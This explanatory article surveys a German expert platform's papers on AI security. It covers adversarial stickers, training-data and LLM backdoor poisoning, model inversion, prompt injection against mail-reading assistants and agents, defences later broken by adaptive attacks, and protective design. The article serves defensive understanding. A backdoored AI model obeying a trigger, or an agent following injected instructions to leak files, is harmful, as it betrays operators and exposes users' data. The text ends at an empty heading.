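# Plattform Lernende Systeme on the security of AI systems and attacks against them

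## The platform and the attacks it describes

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") is a German network of experts on artificial intelligence. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech (the national academy of engineering) and an expert forum on autonomous systems. The platform uses "learning system" to mean an AI system that learns its behaviour from data rather than having every step programmed.

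According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's latest progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), the network has roughly 200 members from universities, companies and civil society, all of them volunteers. Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, and Claudia Eckert, acatech's president, head the platform. A steering committee of researchers and executives sets its direction, and seven working groups write its papers. The papers lay out options for companies, authorities and researchers but are not binding. The platform calls itself an independent broker, though the minister co-chairs it and her ministry appoints the steering committee.

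The platform's working group 3 covers IT security, privacy, law and ethics, and has two subgroups. Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Detlef Houdeau of the chipmaker Infineon lead the subgroup on IT security and privacy. Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist in Tübingen, and Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne, lead the subgroup on law and ethics.

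In April 2019 the group published *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* ("Artificial intelligence and IT security"; Müller-Quade et al., 2019), the white paper that classifies the attacks. Its eight authors came from universities, industry and the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists three further papers from the group for 2024. *Edge AI* (July), on running AI close to the user's device, is the closest to security because data protection is one of its themes. *KI im Superwahljahr 2024* (July) covers generative AI and elections, and *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht* (September) covers AI and the law.

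### Training and prediction

A learning system goes through two phases, training and prediction. During training, a program adjusts the numerical weights of a model until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. Müller-Quade and colleagues describe a program that receives labeled pictures of dogs and wolves and derives a model that can sort new pictures. During prediction, the operator gives the model a new input and gets back an answer, which may be a label, a drug dose or a steering angle. Some systems keep learning while in use, so the two phases can overlap.

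Both phases depend on data that an outsider may be able to access. Many learning algorithms, especially neural networks, were not designed for hostile environments. The white paper groups the resulting attacks by the attacker's target or goal. An attacker can alter the inputs to a finished model, corrupt what the model learns, or query the model to extract information from it. According to the paper, as of 2019 researchers had worked on the problem for only a few years, and a systematic understanding was just emerging.

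### Attacks on prediction

Suppose a model *f* assigns the answer *f(x)* to an input *x*. An adversarial input is a changed version *x* + *δ* for which

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The bars stand for a measure of size, such as the largest change to any single pixel, and *ε* is the most change the definition allows. When *ε* is small, the two pictures look the same to a person, but the model gives different answers. If the model's first answer was right, the second is wrong. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer *y\** must achieve *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y\**, which is harder. Müller-Quade and colleagues describe blind spots in the learned model, where a slight manipulation is enough to change the answer, for reasons a human can hardly follow.

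The platform's example is a stop sign with stickers on it. The original experiment comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). Tiny pixel changes do not work on a real street sign, because a camera may not register them and because distance, angle and light keep changing. The researchers therefore computed a pattern that worked across many photographs of the sign, taken under different conditions, and confined it to patches on the sign's surface. The pattern was visible, so they made it resemble graffiti, which drivers ignore. This disguise served the same purpose as a small *ε* in the formal definition, which is to keep people from noticing the attack.

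They built two classifiers of road signs, one trained on American signs (91 percent accurate on test images) and one on German signs (95.7 percent, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones). In the stationary test they photographed a real stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. With black and white stickers on the sign, the first classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. A second set of stickers, imitating graffiti lettering, worked in two thirds of the photographs. Against the second classifier the success rate was 80 percent. The team then fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and took every tenth frame of the video. The first classifier misread 84.8 percent of these frames as the attackers intended, and the second 87.5 percent. With no stickers on the sign, the first classifier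 recognised it in every frame.

The experiment did not test any vehicle's own system, although the white paper states that the learning system in a vehicle could no longer recognise the sign. The researchers ran their own classifiers, whose inner workings they knew completely, on phone footage and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped more loosely, the rate of the intended error dropped to 70 percent for one classifier and 60 percent for the other, although the models still gave some wrong answer in at least 90 percent of cases.

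A car does not receive pictures already cropped to the sign, so it needs a detector, a model that first finds the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that other researchers tried the stickers on leading detectors of the time and did not fool them, but Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method did fool one. The evidence from those years therefore supports the claim that stickers can fool classifiers, but it is contested for detectors and does not show that anyone could have made a production car run a stop sign. Stickers also worked on objects other than road signs. With one sticker, Eykholt and colleagues got a widely used image classifier to label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten photographs. *Adversarial camera stickers* took the idea further by putting the sticker on the camera, so the attacker does not have to touch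 each object.

### Attacks on learning

Data poisoning means manipulating the training data so that the model performs worse or misbehaves in cases the attacker has chosen. It can also create a less noticeable flaw called a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the input and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger. Müller-Quade and colleagues attribute the danger to the size of training sets, which can contain millions of examples and are hard in practice to check for tampering.

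For backdoors, the white paper cites Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, whose experiment does not quite match that description. Liu's team assumed an attacker who downloads a finished model from a public site, alters it and puts it back online, rather than one who poisons the training set. This attacker never has the original training data. The method computes a trigger, such as a faint stamp on a photograph, that strongly activates a few units inside the network. It then reconstructs artificial examples from the model to replace the missing data, and retrains part of the network so that the trigger produces the chosen answer while the model's other behaviour stays the same.

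They did this to five models, which handled faces, speech, people's ages, the attitude of a sentence, and driving. In the first four, accuracy on normal inputs fell by between 0.2 and 3.5 percentage points. Inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 88.6 to 100 percent of cases. The work ran on a laptop. Liu and colleagues write that attacking a very complex model takes less than a day, but their timings for the largest one, a face recogniser with 38 layers, add up to more than three and a half days.

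The white paper's remark about false steering movements comes from a test of the driving model, which steered a car in a simulator. The trigger was a roadside billboard. With the billboard in view, the steering error rose from its normal 0.018 to 0.393, and the car drifted to the right and off the track. A simulator differs greatly from a real road, but the test showed that a small repeated error can add up to a crash when each decision affects the next.

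The mismatch between the white paper's text and its example matters in practice because a company can check every record in its own training data and still take in a backdoor with a model it downloads. Further training may not remove the backdoor. When Liu's team retrained the last layers of the age model to recognise gender instead, its accuracy on normal photographs was about the same as that of a clean model retrained the same way. On photographs with the trigger, its accuracy was 56.0 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for the clean model.

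### Attacks on privacy

The remaining attacks extract information without changing the system's behaviour. The attacker puts well-chosen queries to a trained model and uses the answers to infer the training data or traits of a particular person, or to reconstruct the model itself, which a competitor might want to copy. Müller-Quade and colleagues see the greatest danger in fields such as health care, where the training data are highly sensitive.

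The white paper cites a study of warfarin by Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues. (Its text dates the study to 2018, but its bibliography gives the correct year, 2014.) Warfarin is a blood thinner whose proper dose varies considerably between patients, partly for genetic reasons. A dosing model takes in genetic markers and facts such as age and weight, and returns a recommended dose. Fredrikson's team used such a model in reverse. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and some ordinary facts about the patient can guess the patient's genetic markers by finding the ones that bring the model's recommendation closest to that dose. Researchers call this model inversion. Liu and colleagues note that Fredrikson's group later applied it to decision trees and simple neural networks. Liu's team also used a form of it to reconstruct examples for their backdoors.

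The attacker's guess is probabilistic, and it becomes more accurate the more strongly the model's output depends on the hidden trait. The same dependence makes the dosing model medically useful. Hiding the training records does not remove this dependence, because the attacker uses the relation between genes and dose that the model has learned, and that relation can also hold for patients whose records were not in the training data.

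### What language models have changed

All three experiments date from 2014 to 2018 and concern image classifiers, small networks and a dosing formula. The classes of attack still apply, but large language models, which train on text from the public web and answer in text, have changed the threat of poisoning and introduced an attack that the white paper does not name.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The experiments were the largest of their kind up to then. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with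 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce nonsense after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish, and the backdoored models ended training with rises above 200.

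The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1 percent, which for that model would mean 260 million tokens, or some 155,000 documents of the same length. Writing 250 documents takes little work compared with writing 155,000 and getting them into a training set.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues found that with other backdoors, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one experiment, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the trigger made the model comply with harmful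 requests that it otherwise refused.

The finding has two limits. The researchers tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so the claim that 250 documents suffice for a much larger model is an extrapolation. And when they continued training the language-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a pace that depended on how they had planted it. Still, the result changes how to read the 2019 white paper, in which Müller-Quade's group wrote that the damage depends on the strength of the attack. For language models, that strength now seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents, and the size of the training set gives little protection.

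Attackers can also poison a system at more points than they could in 2019. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the stage they target. Besides pretraining and fine-tuning, its categories include training on human ratings of the model's answers, and retrieval, where a system looks up documents when answering a question and adds them to the model's input. A document planted in such a collection acts through that input, without changing the model's weights.

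Prompt injection works in the same way. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against the operator's intent. The operator's rules, the user's question and any retrieved document all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. For example, an assistant that summarises incoming mail may add details from other messages to its reply if one message contains an instruction to do so.

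This attack happens at prediction time, but the formula for adversarial inputs hardly describes it. The inserted text need not be small, and a person who read it would understand it at once. The attack exploits the model's ability to follow written instructions, which is what makes the model useful, rather than a blind spot like the one the stickers exploited. The damage depends on what the operator has connected to the model. A chatbot without access to records or tools can give a bad answer, while one that can open customer files and send messages can leak those files.

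The name came into use only after 2019, but Müller-Quade and colleagues anticipated the harm. They warned that attackers might target chatbots to get hold of personal data or to make the bot manipulate its users into giving up sensitive information. They also advised public authorities that use chatbots to make sure nobody could reach personal data by tricking the AI components. Their warning does not cover the indirect route, in which the attacker never contacts the chatbot and only has to leave a text where the chatbot will read it.

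## Protecting a learning system from design to disposal

In March 2022 two of the platform's working groups published *KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern* ("Protecting AI systems, preventing misuse"), which sets out a procedure for choosing protection against attacks. The paper, by Beyerer and Müller-Quade, starts with a system's purpose and works towards the measures it needs. Jürgen Beyerer, of a Fraunhofer institute for optronics and image analysis, led the work for the group on hostile environments such as the deep sea and disaster areas, which may be why the paper covers drones as well as hospitals and offices.

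### From misuse to measures

The procedure starts by defining misuse as using an AI system against its purpose in a way that harms fundamental values, such as physical or mental integrity, freedoms and rights, privacy, property or the environment. A new use that causes no such harm is not misuse. For example, a team's trainers could use software that spots unusual movements in video to notice a player's slight injury. A state that uses the same software to watch a minority, however, is misusing it.

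This definition widens the range of possible attackers. Beyerer and Müller-Quade list state bodies, terrorists, competitors and criminals, but also the organisation that runs the system. In one of their scenarios, a manufacturer uses tools that adapt to each worker's routine and state of mind, then uses the data to monitor individual performance. A security review limited to intruders would miss this case, because the manufacturer has full technical access rights to the data. Beyerer and Müller-Quade advise defenders to consider what each type of attacker would gain from the attacker's point of view.

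Defenders then decide what to protect: the system itself (hardware, software and data), its mission (the task and its target values) or its surroundings (people, places and other AI systems). They should give the best protection to whatever would cause the worst harm if misused, while giving some weight to how likely an attack is. The mission is listed separately because an attacker can ruin a task while leaving the system intact, for instance by delaying an order or falsifying the results.

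The defenders list possible attacks for each of these targets. Attacks on the system's surroundings are easy to overlook because they may require no intrusion. In 2020, an artist pulled a handcart with 99 mobile phones through the streets, and a map service reported a traffic jam.

The defenders choose measures only after that, weighing costs against benefits. How much protection a system needs depends on the damage that misuse could do and on the system's autonomy. At low autonomy, a person steers or checks the system and can stop many attacks. At high autonomy, a supervisor must watch the system closely to step in on time. The paper gives no scale or formula for these criteria, so two careful teams could follow the procedure and end up with different protection.

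The procedure covers a system from design and production through operation, maintenance and updates to disposal. Someone may build in a backdoor at the design stage, and a manipulated maintenance system can endanger every AI system it services. The procedure lists disposal as a phase but includes no measure specific to it, which is a gap because a discarded model still allows the privacy attacks described above. Whoever retires a system should delete the model along with the training data.

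### What each measure guards against

Beyerer and Müller-Quade assume that ordinary IT security, such as firewalls, encryption, updates and managed accounts, is already in place. Their further measures address what is specific to learning systems.

**Training data.** To guard against data poisoning, the owners of the data should document how they selected it, and an independent party should be able to check it. Only authorised people should be able to add to it. The platform had already worked out these rules for hospitals two years earlier. *Sichere KI-Systeme für die Medizin* ("Secure AI systems for medicine", Müller-Quade, 2020) examines a fictional assistant for cancer treatment. One manipulation it considers would make the assistant recommend the most expensive drug most often. To upload training data, a doctor might have to present an electronic professional card and enter a PIN. The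 operator would also check the integrity of the data before each learning step.

A dishonest insider with a valid card would pass the first of these checks. The 2020 paper does consider an employee who enters false data and a hospital that withholds some records. It proposes detecting missing records by comparing the number of new entries with the known number of cases of a disease.

These measures suit a hospital, which knows where its data come from, much better than they suit a language model. Nobody authorises the people who write the public web pages a language model is trained on, and a company that downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect.

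**Learning during use.** A system that keeps learning after its release can pick up harmful examples. The operator can confine learning to certain places or situations, slow it down between maintenance dates, require a person to approve what the system has learned, or test the new behaviour on a separate model first. These measures limit how much a few bad examples can change the system before someone checks it. The reviewer still has to recognise harmful changes, and backdoors are hard to spot.

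A fixed rule set compares the system's state with a list of forbidden actions and intervenes when it finds a match, switching the system off if necessary. The system must not be able to change the rules directly through learning, and at least two people should have to approve any change. Because the rules apply to the action, they work the same way whether the cause was poisoned data, an adversarial input or a malicious order. They cover only the dangers the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect.

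**Limits on functions.** An operator can disable a machine's abilities at certain times and places. Geofencing, for example, uses coordinates to keep a drone out of an area. Attackers can get around it by jamming or faking the position signal, so the authors suggest the machine also check its surroundings with its own sensors before it unlocks an ability.

Logging orders, situations and actions lets the operator reconstruct an attack and keep it from happening again. The logs can stop a first attack only if a person or program reads them in time.

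In federated learning, each site trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a central server, which combines the models. The raw data stay at each site, which protects privacy. Federated learning does little against poisoning, because the central operator cannot inspect the training data.

The platform's papers disagree about how much privacy such methods provide. In the factory scenario, the 2022 paper states that a company using federated learning can do without anonymisation and data minimisation. The 2020 paper is more cautious about a similar method, in which a single model is passed from hospital to hospital and trained at each one. Müller-Quade and colleagues warn that the model may carry personal data with it, and that comparing the model before and after training at a hospital could reveal something about the patients there. They advise against the method until researchers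 understand it better, unless the model stays inside protected hardware and is encrypted in transit. Anyone who receives the local models in federated learning can make the same comparison, so the more cautious view is safer to follow.

**A technical fallback.** In *Artificial Intelligence and IT Security*, the 2019 English summary of the platform's first security paper, Müller-Quade urged special care with self-learning systems in security-critical uses. One such precaution is a fallback, a simpler mechanism that takes over when the learning system fails or falls under someone else's control. The 2022 paper applies the idea to a self-driving car that terrorists have manipulated. The passenger switches off autonomous driving and steers the car to safety. But the attackers in this scenario may also have reached the control electronics, and a switch that depends on those electronics would then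 do nothing, so the fallback needs a separate connection to the brakes.

### The kidney transplant

Seven fictional scenarios illustrate the procedure, each told once with protection and once without. The most detailed is set in a transplant centre from 2030 onwards. In it, a laboratory sequences genetic material from the immune cells of donors and recipients, and an algorithm predicts the risk that a recipient will form antibodies against a donor's kidney. A patient with chronic kidney failure hires a hacker to move him up the waiting list.

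The hacker plants malware in the laboratory's information system. The malware checks which organs are available, then keeps adjusting the patient's laboratory values and rerunning the algorithm until it outputs a compatibility of at least 95 percent. Against normal practice, the transplant centre relies on this figure alone and operates. Complications begin within days. The patient needs high doses of immunosuppressants and keeps catching infections. Each time the doctors pause the drugs, his body attacks the kidney, until he loses it and returns to dialysis. Meanwhile, patients who may have needed the organ more urgently have moved down the list.

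The malware manipulates inputs, not the training data. Unlike the classifier that misread the stop sign with stickers on it, this algorithm may be making no mistake, since a patient with the reported values might well be compatible. The centre therefore has to find out whether the values belong to the patient. A more robust model, documented training data or slower learning would not help.

In the protected version of the story, the first warning is a pattern in the access logs: a cluster of queries at night, when the laboratory usually processes few, and a single source repeatedly sending genetic data with only tiny differences. The intruder left these traces while searching for a good score. A more patient intruder could send one query a day, during working hours, from a busy computer. Or the intruder could first copy the algorithm by querying it, search for suitable values on the copy,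 and then send the laboratory a single ordinary query. The 2020 paper calls such copying model stealing and reports that no effective protection existed at the time, although analysing the queries might reveal the copying.

The laboratory also keeps a database where the software can add entries but never overwrite them. A program checks whether each change fits the staff's working hours and an actual laboratory order. The database preserves the evidence as long as the true value was recorded before the malware changed it. An intruder who altered the values on their way from the sequencing machine would leave no earlier entry to compare them with.

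The algorithm also explains its score by reporting which genetic features led to it and how common they are in the population. In the scenario, this leads the staff to notice that the patient has spent remarkably little time on the waiting list, and his kidney specialist confirms that his kidneys still work fairly well. Neither fact is part of the explanation as described. A doctor exposes the fraud by asking a colleague who has separate knowledge of the patient. An intruder willing to wait would choose a common genetic profile and leave the client on the list for a plausible time, and the explanation would then accurately describe false data. A call to the specialist could still uncover the fraud, but nothing in the explanation would prompt it.

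The strongest check is the lymphocytotoxicity test, a traditional laboratory test of whether the recipient's immune system reacts to the donor's tissue markers. In the scenario, it shows a strong reaction, so the centre gives the organ to someone else. Because the test uses real samples, an intruder cannot defeat it by waiting and would have to swap a sample or falsify the result. The hacker in the scenario could falsify the result, because the centre orders the test from the laboratory whose information system the hacker has already entered. The result should therefore reach the centre by another route.

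The test also checks only compatibility. If a compatible patient falsified only his kidney function to jump the queue, the test would not detect it, and the harm to the people behind him would be the same. To catch this, the centre needs the kidney specialist's own records or the independent monitoring of waiting lists that the paper also recommends.

### The stadium drones

Another scenario shows why a rule set should be separate from the system it restrains. A swarm of AI-controlled drones is watching the stadium at a football World Cup final. Hackers have smuggled malware into the control centre on a doctored memory chip. The malware changes the sea-level value that the drones use to calculate their height. The control centre sends the change to every drone as a routine update, and the drones drop 200 metres into the crowd.

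In the protected version, a rule forbids the drones from coming within five metres of a person. Ultrasonic or radar sensors measure the distance directly, so the false sea level does not affect them, and the drones brake. If the rule had relied on the same height data, or if the same update could have rewritten it, it would have failed with everything else. This is a reason to isolate the rule set and have it certified separately. Beyerer and Müller-Quade would ideally have a different manufacturer build it, which also makes a shared flaw less likely.

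Absolute rules can prevent necessary action in an emergency. Plattform Lernende Systeme notes elsewhere in its paper that operators might temporarily suspend a restriction when lives are in danger. Any way to suspend a rule is also a way for an attacker to get past it, so it needs at least as much protection as the rule.

### How well defences hold

The white paper did not test how well any of these measures work. In each scenario's good ending, the protection works because the scenario is written that way. The scenarios support the claim that a measure could plausibly help, but not the introduction's statement that the measures make clear how effectively misuse can be prevented.

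The history of defensive distillation gives reason for caution. Around 2016, it seemed to be a good defence against adversarial inputs. The method trains a second network on the graded probabilities that a first network produces, which made small changes to the input less effective in the attacks known at the time. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from about 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017) then introduced new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. The original figure measured the defence only against attacks that existed when its inventors tested it.

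Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defences.

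Cyberagentur, the German federal agency for cybersecurity innovation, also treats the problem as unsolved. According to its *AI training under fire* (2026), it is spending 25 million euros over five years on a competition for robust and secure machine learning. A phase on data security ended in November 2025 and produced a set of evaluation tools, AI agents that attack and defend test systems, and a framework for verification. In January 2026 the three remaining teams turned to protecting the training process against manipulation, the danger that the platform had described in 2019. Cyberagentur calls the data phase successful but does not report how many attacks the new tools stop.

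Beyerer and Müller-Quade address part of this criticism by stating that they offer individual components, and that a complete strategy depends too much on the particular case to be written in general terms. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a finished plan, but it leaves open whether the components work, which someone has to know before combining them.

The failed defences can guide the choice of components. Distillation and many of the defences that Nasr's team broke depend on a model resisting or recognising the attack. Where misuse could do serious damage, components without that dependence should be funded first, such as an isolated rule set, a disabled function or an independent laboratory test. These can also fail, through a faulty sensor or a forgotten exception, but an engineer can look for such faults without knowing how a neural network reaches its answers.

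### Advice for companies that use generative AI

The 2022 paper was written for vehicles, drones, hospitals and factories, and it mentions language models mainly as a tool for criminals. The platform's *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* ("Using generative AI responsibly", April 2026), by Houdeau and Peissner, addresses companies that use such models themselves. It recommends that every company write its own guidelines on how staff process data, how the company protects its systems from manipulation and how it keeps sensitive information from leaking. The guidelines should also set standards for what the models produce, including what to do about invented facts and bias.

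The paper is most specific about employees who use AI tools without the IT department's knowledge, often on private devices. Once someone enters confidential information into a public tool, the company cannot get it back. Houdeau and Peissner therefore want companies to provide approved tools, restrict access and train their staff. Offering approved tools is sensible advice, because employees would still want to use AI if companies only banned it.

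Plattform Lernende Systeme calls for security by design, which means building protection against attackers into AI systems from the first stage of development. Companies should analyse threats early, validate inputs, use vetted training data and commission simulated attacks, known as red teaming. The general part of the paper ends with nine recommendations. One applies security by design to the whole life of a system, from preparing the data and choosing a model to daily operation. It also covers familiar measures such as automatic software updates and multi-factor logins, and advises companies to adopt new methods for verifying a model's behaviour as soon as they become available. Another recommendation deals with data protection, including clear responsibility for outside software and data. The others mostly concern working culture, pilot projects, productivity, governance and the law.

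Much of this would apply to any business software. The advice that best fits language models, in a later chapter on managing a company's knowledge, is to keep sensitive data out of the training of widely used models and connect it from outside, through a system that retrieves documents when it needs them. Access rules can then determine which documents the system may retrieve for each employee. This limits what a manipulated model can leak, because it never receives the files that the employee isn't allowed to see. Prompt manipulation is mentioned only briefly, as one of several risks that generative AI might one day help to detect.

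A box defines AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks largely on their own. A footnote refers readers to the platform's other publications for a comparison of agents with generative AI. The guidelines do not specify which tools an agent may use, which actions need a person's approval or how to stop an agent mid-task.

The 2022 procedure is more useful here, although it was written with machines in mind. It ties protection to a system's autonomy and the damage it could do, and an agent with access to customer files and a mail account scores high on both. Limiting the agent's functions could mean letting it read only the files of the customer whose request it is handling. A few lines of ordinary code outside the model could serve as a fixed rule, holding any message to an unknown address until an employee approves it. If a prompt injection causes the model to try to send the files to a stranger,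 the rule holds the message, but the employee still has to read it before deciding whether to approve it.

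## Preparing for attackers who use AI

Attackers can also use AI against ordinary computer systems, whether or not the victim runs any AI. In the 2019 white paper, Müller-Quade and colleagues call this the dual-use potential of AI, because a method that helps a defender find a flaw can also help an attacker.

### The 2019 forecast

The group expected AI to make deception more personal. Employees are more likely to open a harmful file if the message fits their work and contacts, but researching each victim takes time. AI can gather public information about a person and write a matching message, so criminals could send personalised messages on a scale that once allowed only generic ones.

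They also expected AI to help attackers search for software flaws faster. A machine learning program can learn the patterns of known flaws and look for similar ones elsewhere. It can also read newly published descriptions of flaws and check which websites still have them, making the days between publication and repair more dangerous.

Malware would improve as well. Attackers can buy a security product, test their malware against it in a laboratory, learn which network traffic it accepts as legitimate and disguise their own traffic to match. Attackers would also use AI to imitate people. Synthetic voices and images could defeat voice and face checks, and a model of someone's typing could fool a system that recognises users by their keystrokes.

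Müller-Quade's group did not think many attackers could do all this yet. Developing AI for attacks took computing power, large data sets and expertise, which the group presumed only states and well-funded criminal organisations had. The group conceded that the software was fairly easy to get, since programmers often reproduced new algorithms within weeks. Overall, it judged that attackers still lagged behind serious developers. Müller-Quade's English summary adds that the risk "should not be overplayed".

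### Three asymmetries

Defenders needed that lead, because the white paper describes three asymmetries that favour the attacker.

Attackers have a technical advantage because they need only one flaw in one line of code. Defenders have to repair known flaws and guard against unknown ones, many of which are hidden in components from suppliers.

The regulatory asymmetry is that defenders must follow laws that an attacker on another continent can ignore. For example, a German company that wants to record its employees' typing to spot intruders must comply with data protection rules.

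Attackers can get defenders' tools more easily than defenders can get theirs. Security products are sold on the open market, so attackers can buy them and practise against them. Defenders can get some attack tools for testing their own systems, but malware is harder to obtain, and buying it on the darknet may be illegal. Attackers also often have more money than the small firms and institutions they target.

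The group left open whether AI would widen the gap.

### A forged email from the chief executive

In 2022, Beyerer and Müller-Quade illustrated the forecast about deception with a scenario. A prosperous company has put interviews with its executives and press releases on its website. A criminal group uses texts like these to train a language model to write like the chief executive. The group then emails the accounts department, asking staff to reply at once and open the attachment. The attachment contains ransomware that stops the company from producing its invoices automatically, and the criminals demand a ransom.

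The paper cites the 2021 extortion of the American pipeline operator Colonial, which paid five million dollars. Several states ran short of fuel for a time. The paper also cites security researchers who showed that language models could write more convincing emails of this kind than people could.

In the scenario's good ending, a spam filter with AI functions raises the alarm. The filter has learned from known forgeries and each account's normal correspondence, and it checks the sender's address, the wording and the message's technical data. The wording is the weak point, because the better the criminals' model imitates the chief executive, the less the text differs from the filter's profile of normal mail. The filter must then rely on the address and the technical data, which may also look normal if the criminals have taken over the executive's real account.

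Beyerer and Müller-Quade therefore add measures for the staff. An employee who doubts a message should ask for confirmation by writing to the executive's known address, not by replying. Staff should be able to report suspicious mail to a central team that warns everyone else, and regular training should keep them alert. Asking for confirmation works however well the email is written, but only if the employee has doubts. A company could remove that condition by requiring confirmation for every unusual request. If the criminals control the executive's real account, they can answer the question themselves. A phone call to a known number is safer, and an imitated voice is of little use to them because the employee places the call.

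### Ten attacks among a million events

To find the many attacks that do not arrive by email, the 2019 paper recommends intrusion detection systems, which monitor activity on computers or across a network. A conventional system compares events with the recorded traces of known attacks. It recognises those attacks quickly but misses new ones, and someone has to keep its database up to date. A learning system can add anomaly detection. It learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can notice an attack that nobody has recorded before.

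According to Müller-Quade and colleagues, AI can distinguish normal events from abnormal ones, but only human analysts, or rules they have written, can judge whether an event is hostile. An employee who downloads a thousand files the night before a deadline is behaving abnormally but doing no harm, while an intruder who uses a stolen password during office hours may look normal. The group wanted AI to rank alerts and handle some of the routine ones, so that scarce analysts could concentrate on important cases.

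The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. A company's systems record one million events a day, ten of them hostile. The detector flags 99 percent of the hostile events and, by mistake, 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. On average that gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 correct alerts and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The probability that any given alert is real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01,

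or about one in a hundred. Perfect detection would barely change this, because there would still be about 1,000 false alerts for ten real ones. The trouble is that harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 100,000 to one. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent.

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the false ones alone take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten people. A ranking that reliably put the real alerts among the top hundred would cut the work to about eight hours. But attacks that resemble normal activity would rank near the bottom, and attackers who test their malware against security products are trying to make this happen. The example overstates the difficulty in one respect, because an intruder usually causes several suspicious events and the analysts may need to catch only one.

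Müller-Quade's group warned that people might trust the AI blindly when a situation becomes too complex for them. With a hundred false alarms for every real one, analysts are at least as likely to ignore a real attack, because they get used to dismissing alerts. The group was also cautious about automatic responses. Existing tools followed instructions people had written, such as locking a phone after too many failed logins. In future, an AI system might learn from analysts' decisions and suggest responses in similar cases, ideally with an explanation.

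### Who should do what

The white paper recommends that large firms buy detection tools with AI functions and run them themselves, and suggests that smaller firms could buy the protection as a service. In a survey it cites, two thirds of small and medium-sized firms said that IT security was very important to them, but only 20 percent had carried out a security analysis. Reasons for not doing one included cost, time, a lack of qualified staff and a confusing range of advice.

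The group therefore wanted the state to expand the advice and training that existing competence centres offer to small firms, and to provide a guide to these services. It also wanted the state to train more security specialists, keep their curricula current and include basic IT security in subjects such as mechanical engineering. AI could ease the shortage of specialists for a while, but the group warned companies that replacing qualified people with cheap AI tools would not work in the long run.

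Buying a service makes sense for a small firm because a provider can spread the cost of a team of analysts over many customers. The firm still has some decisions to make. The contract should specify who has the authority to disconnect the billing system if the provider discovers an intruder at three in the morning, and who installs the updates.

### Generative AI for defence

In the platform's April 2026 paper, Houdeau and Peissner write that generative AI might, in the medium term, detect patterns in log files and network events that older methods find only with difficulty, but that this still needs considerable research and development. They see more immediate uses in simulated attacks, where a model can vary the attack and tailor it to the company without disturbing live systems. Models can also help connect related security events and rank alerts, which reduces alarm fatigue. Other uses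 include checking compliance documents and writing training material for staff.

The 2019 group had already given AI the job of ranking alerts. A language model could also take written context into account, such as a notice that the company is moving its servers that weekend. But outsiders can influence some of the text in log files, so a model that reads it is exposed to prompt injection. The model should not be able to close an alert without a person's approval.

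Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI*, an overview from the security institute that Claudia Eckert heads, goes further. It lists defence without human intervention among the opportunities, provided the AI's decisions are transparent and comprehensible. This is the institute's view, not the platform's, although Eckert also co-heads the platform. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more cautious. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) states that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much with it. One likely reason is that an attacker whose AI agent fails can try again, whereas a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a server has interrupted the company's own work.

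### The forecast and the events of 2025 and 2026

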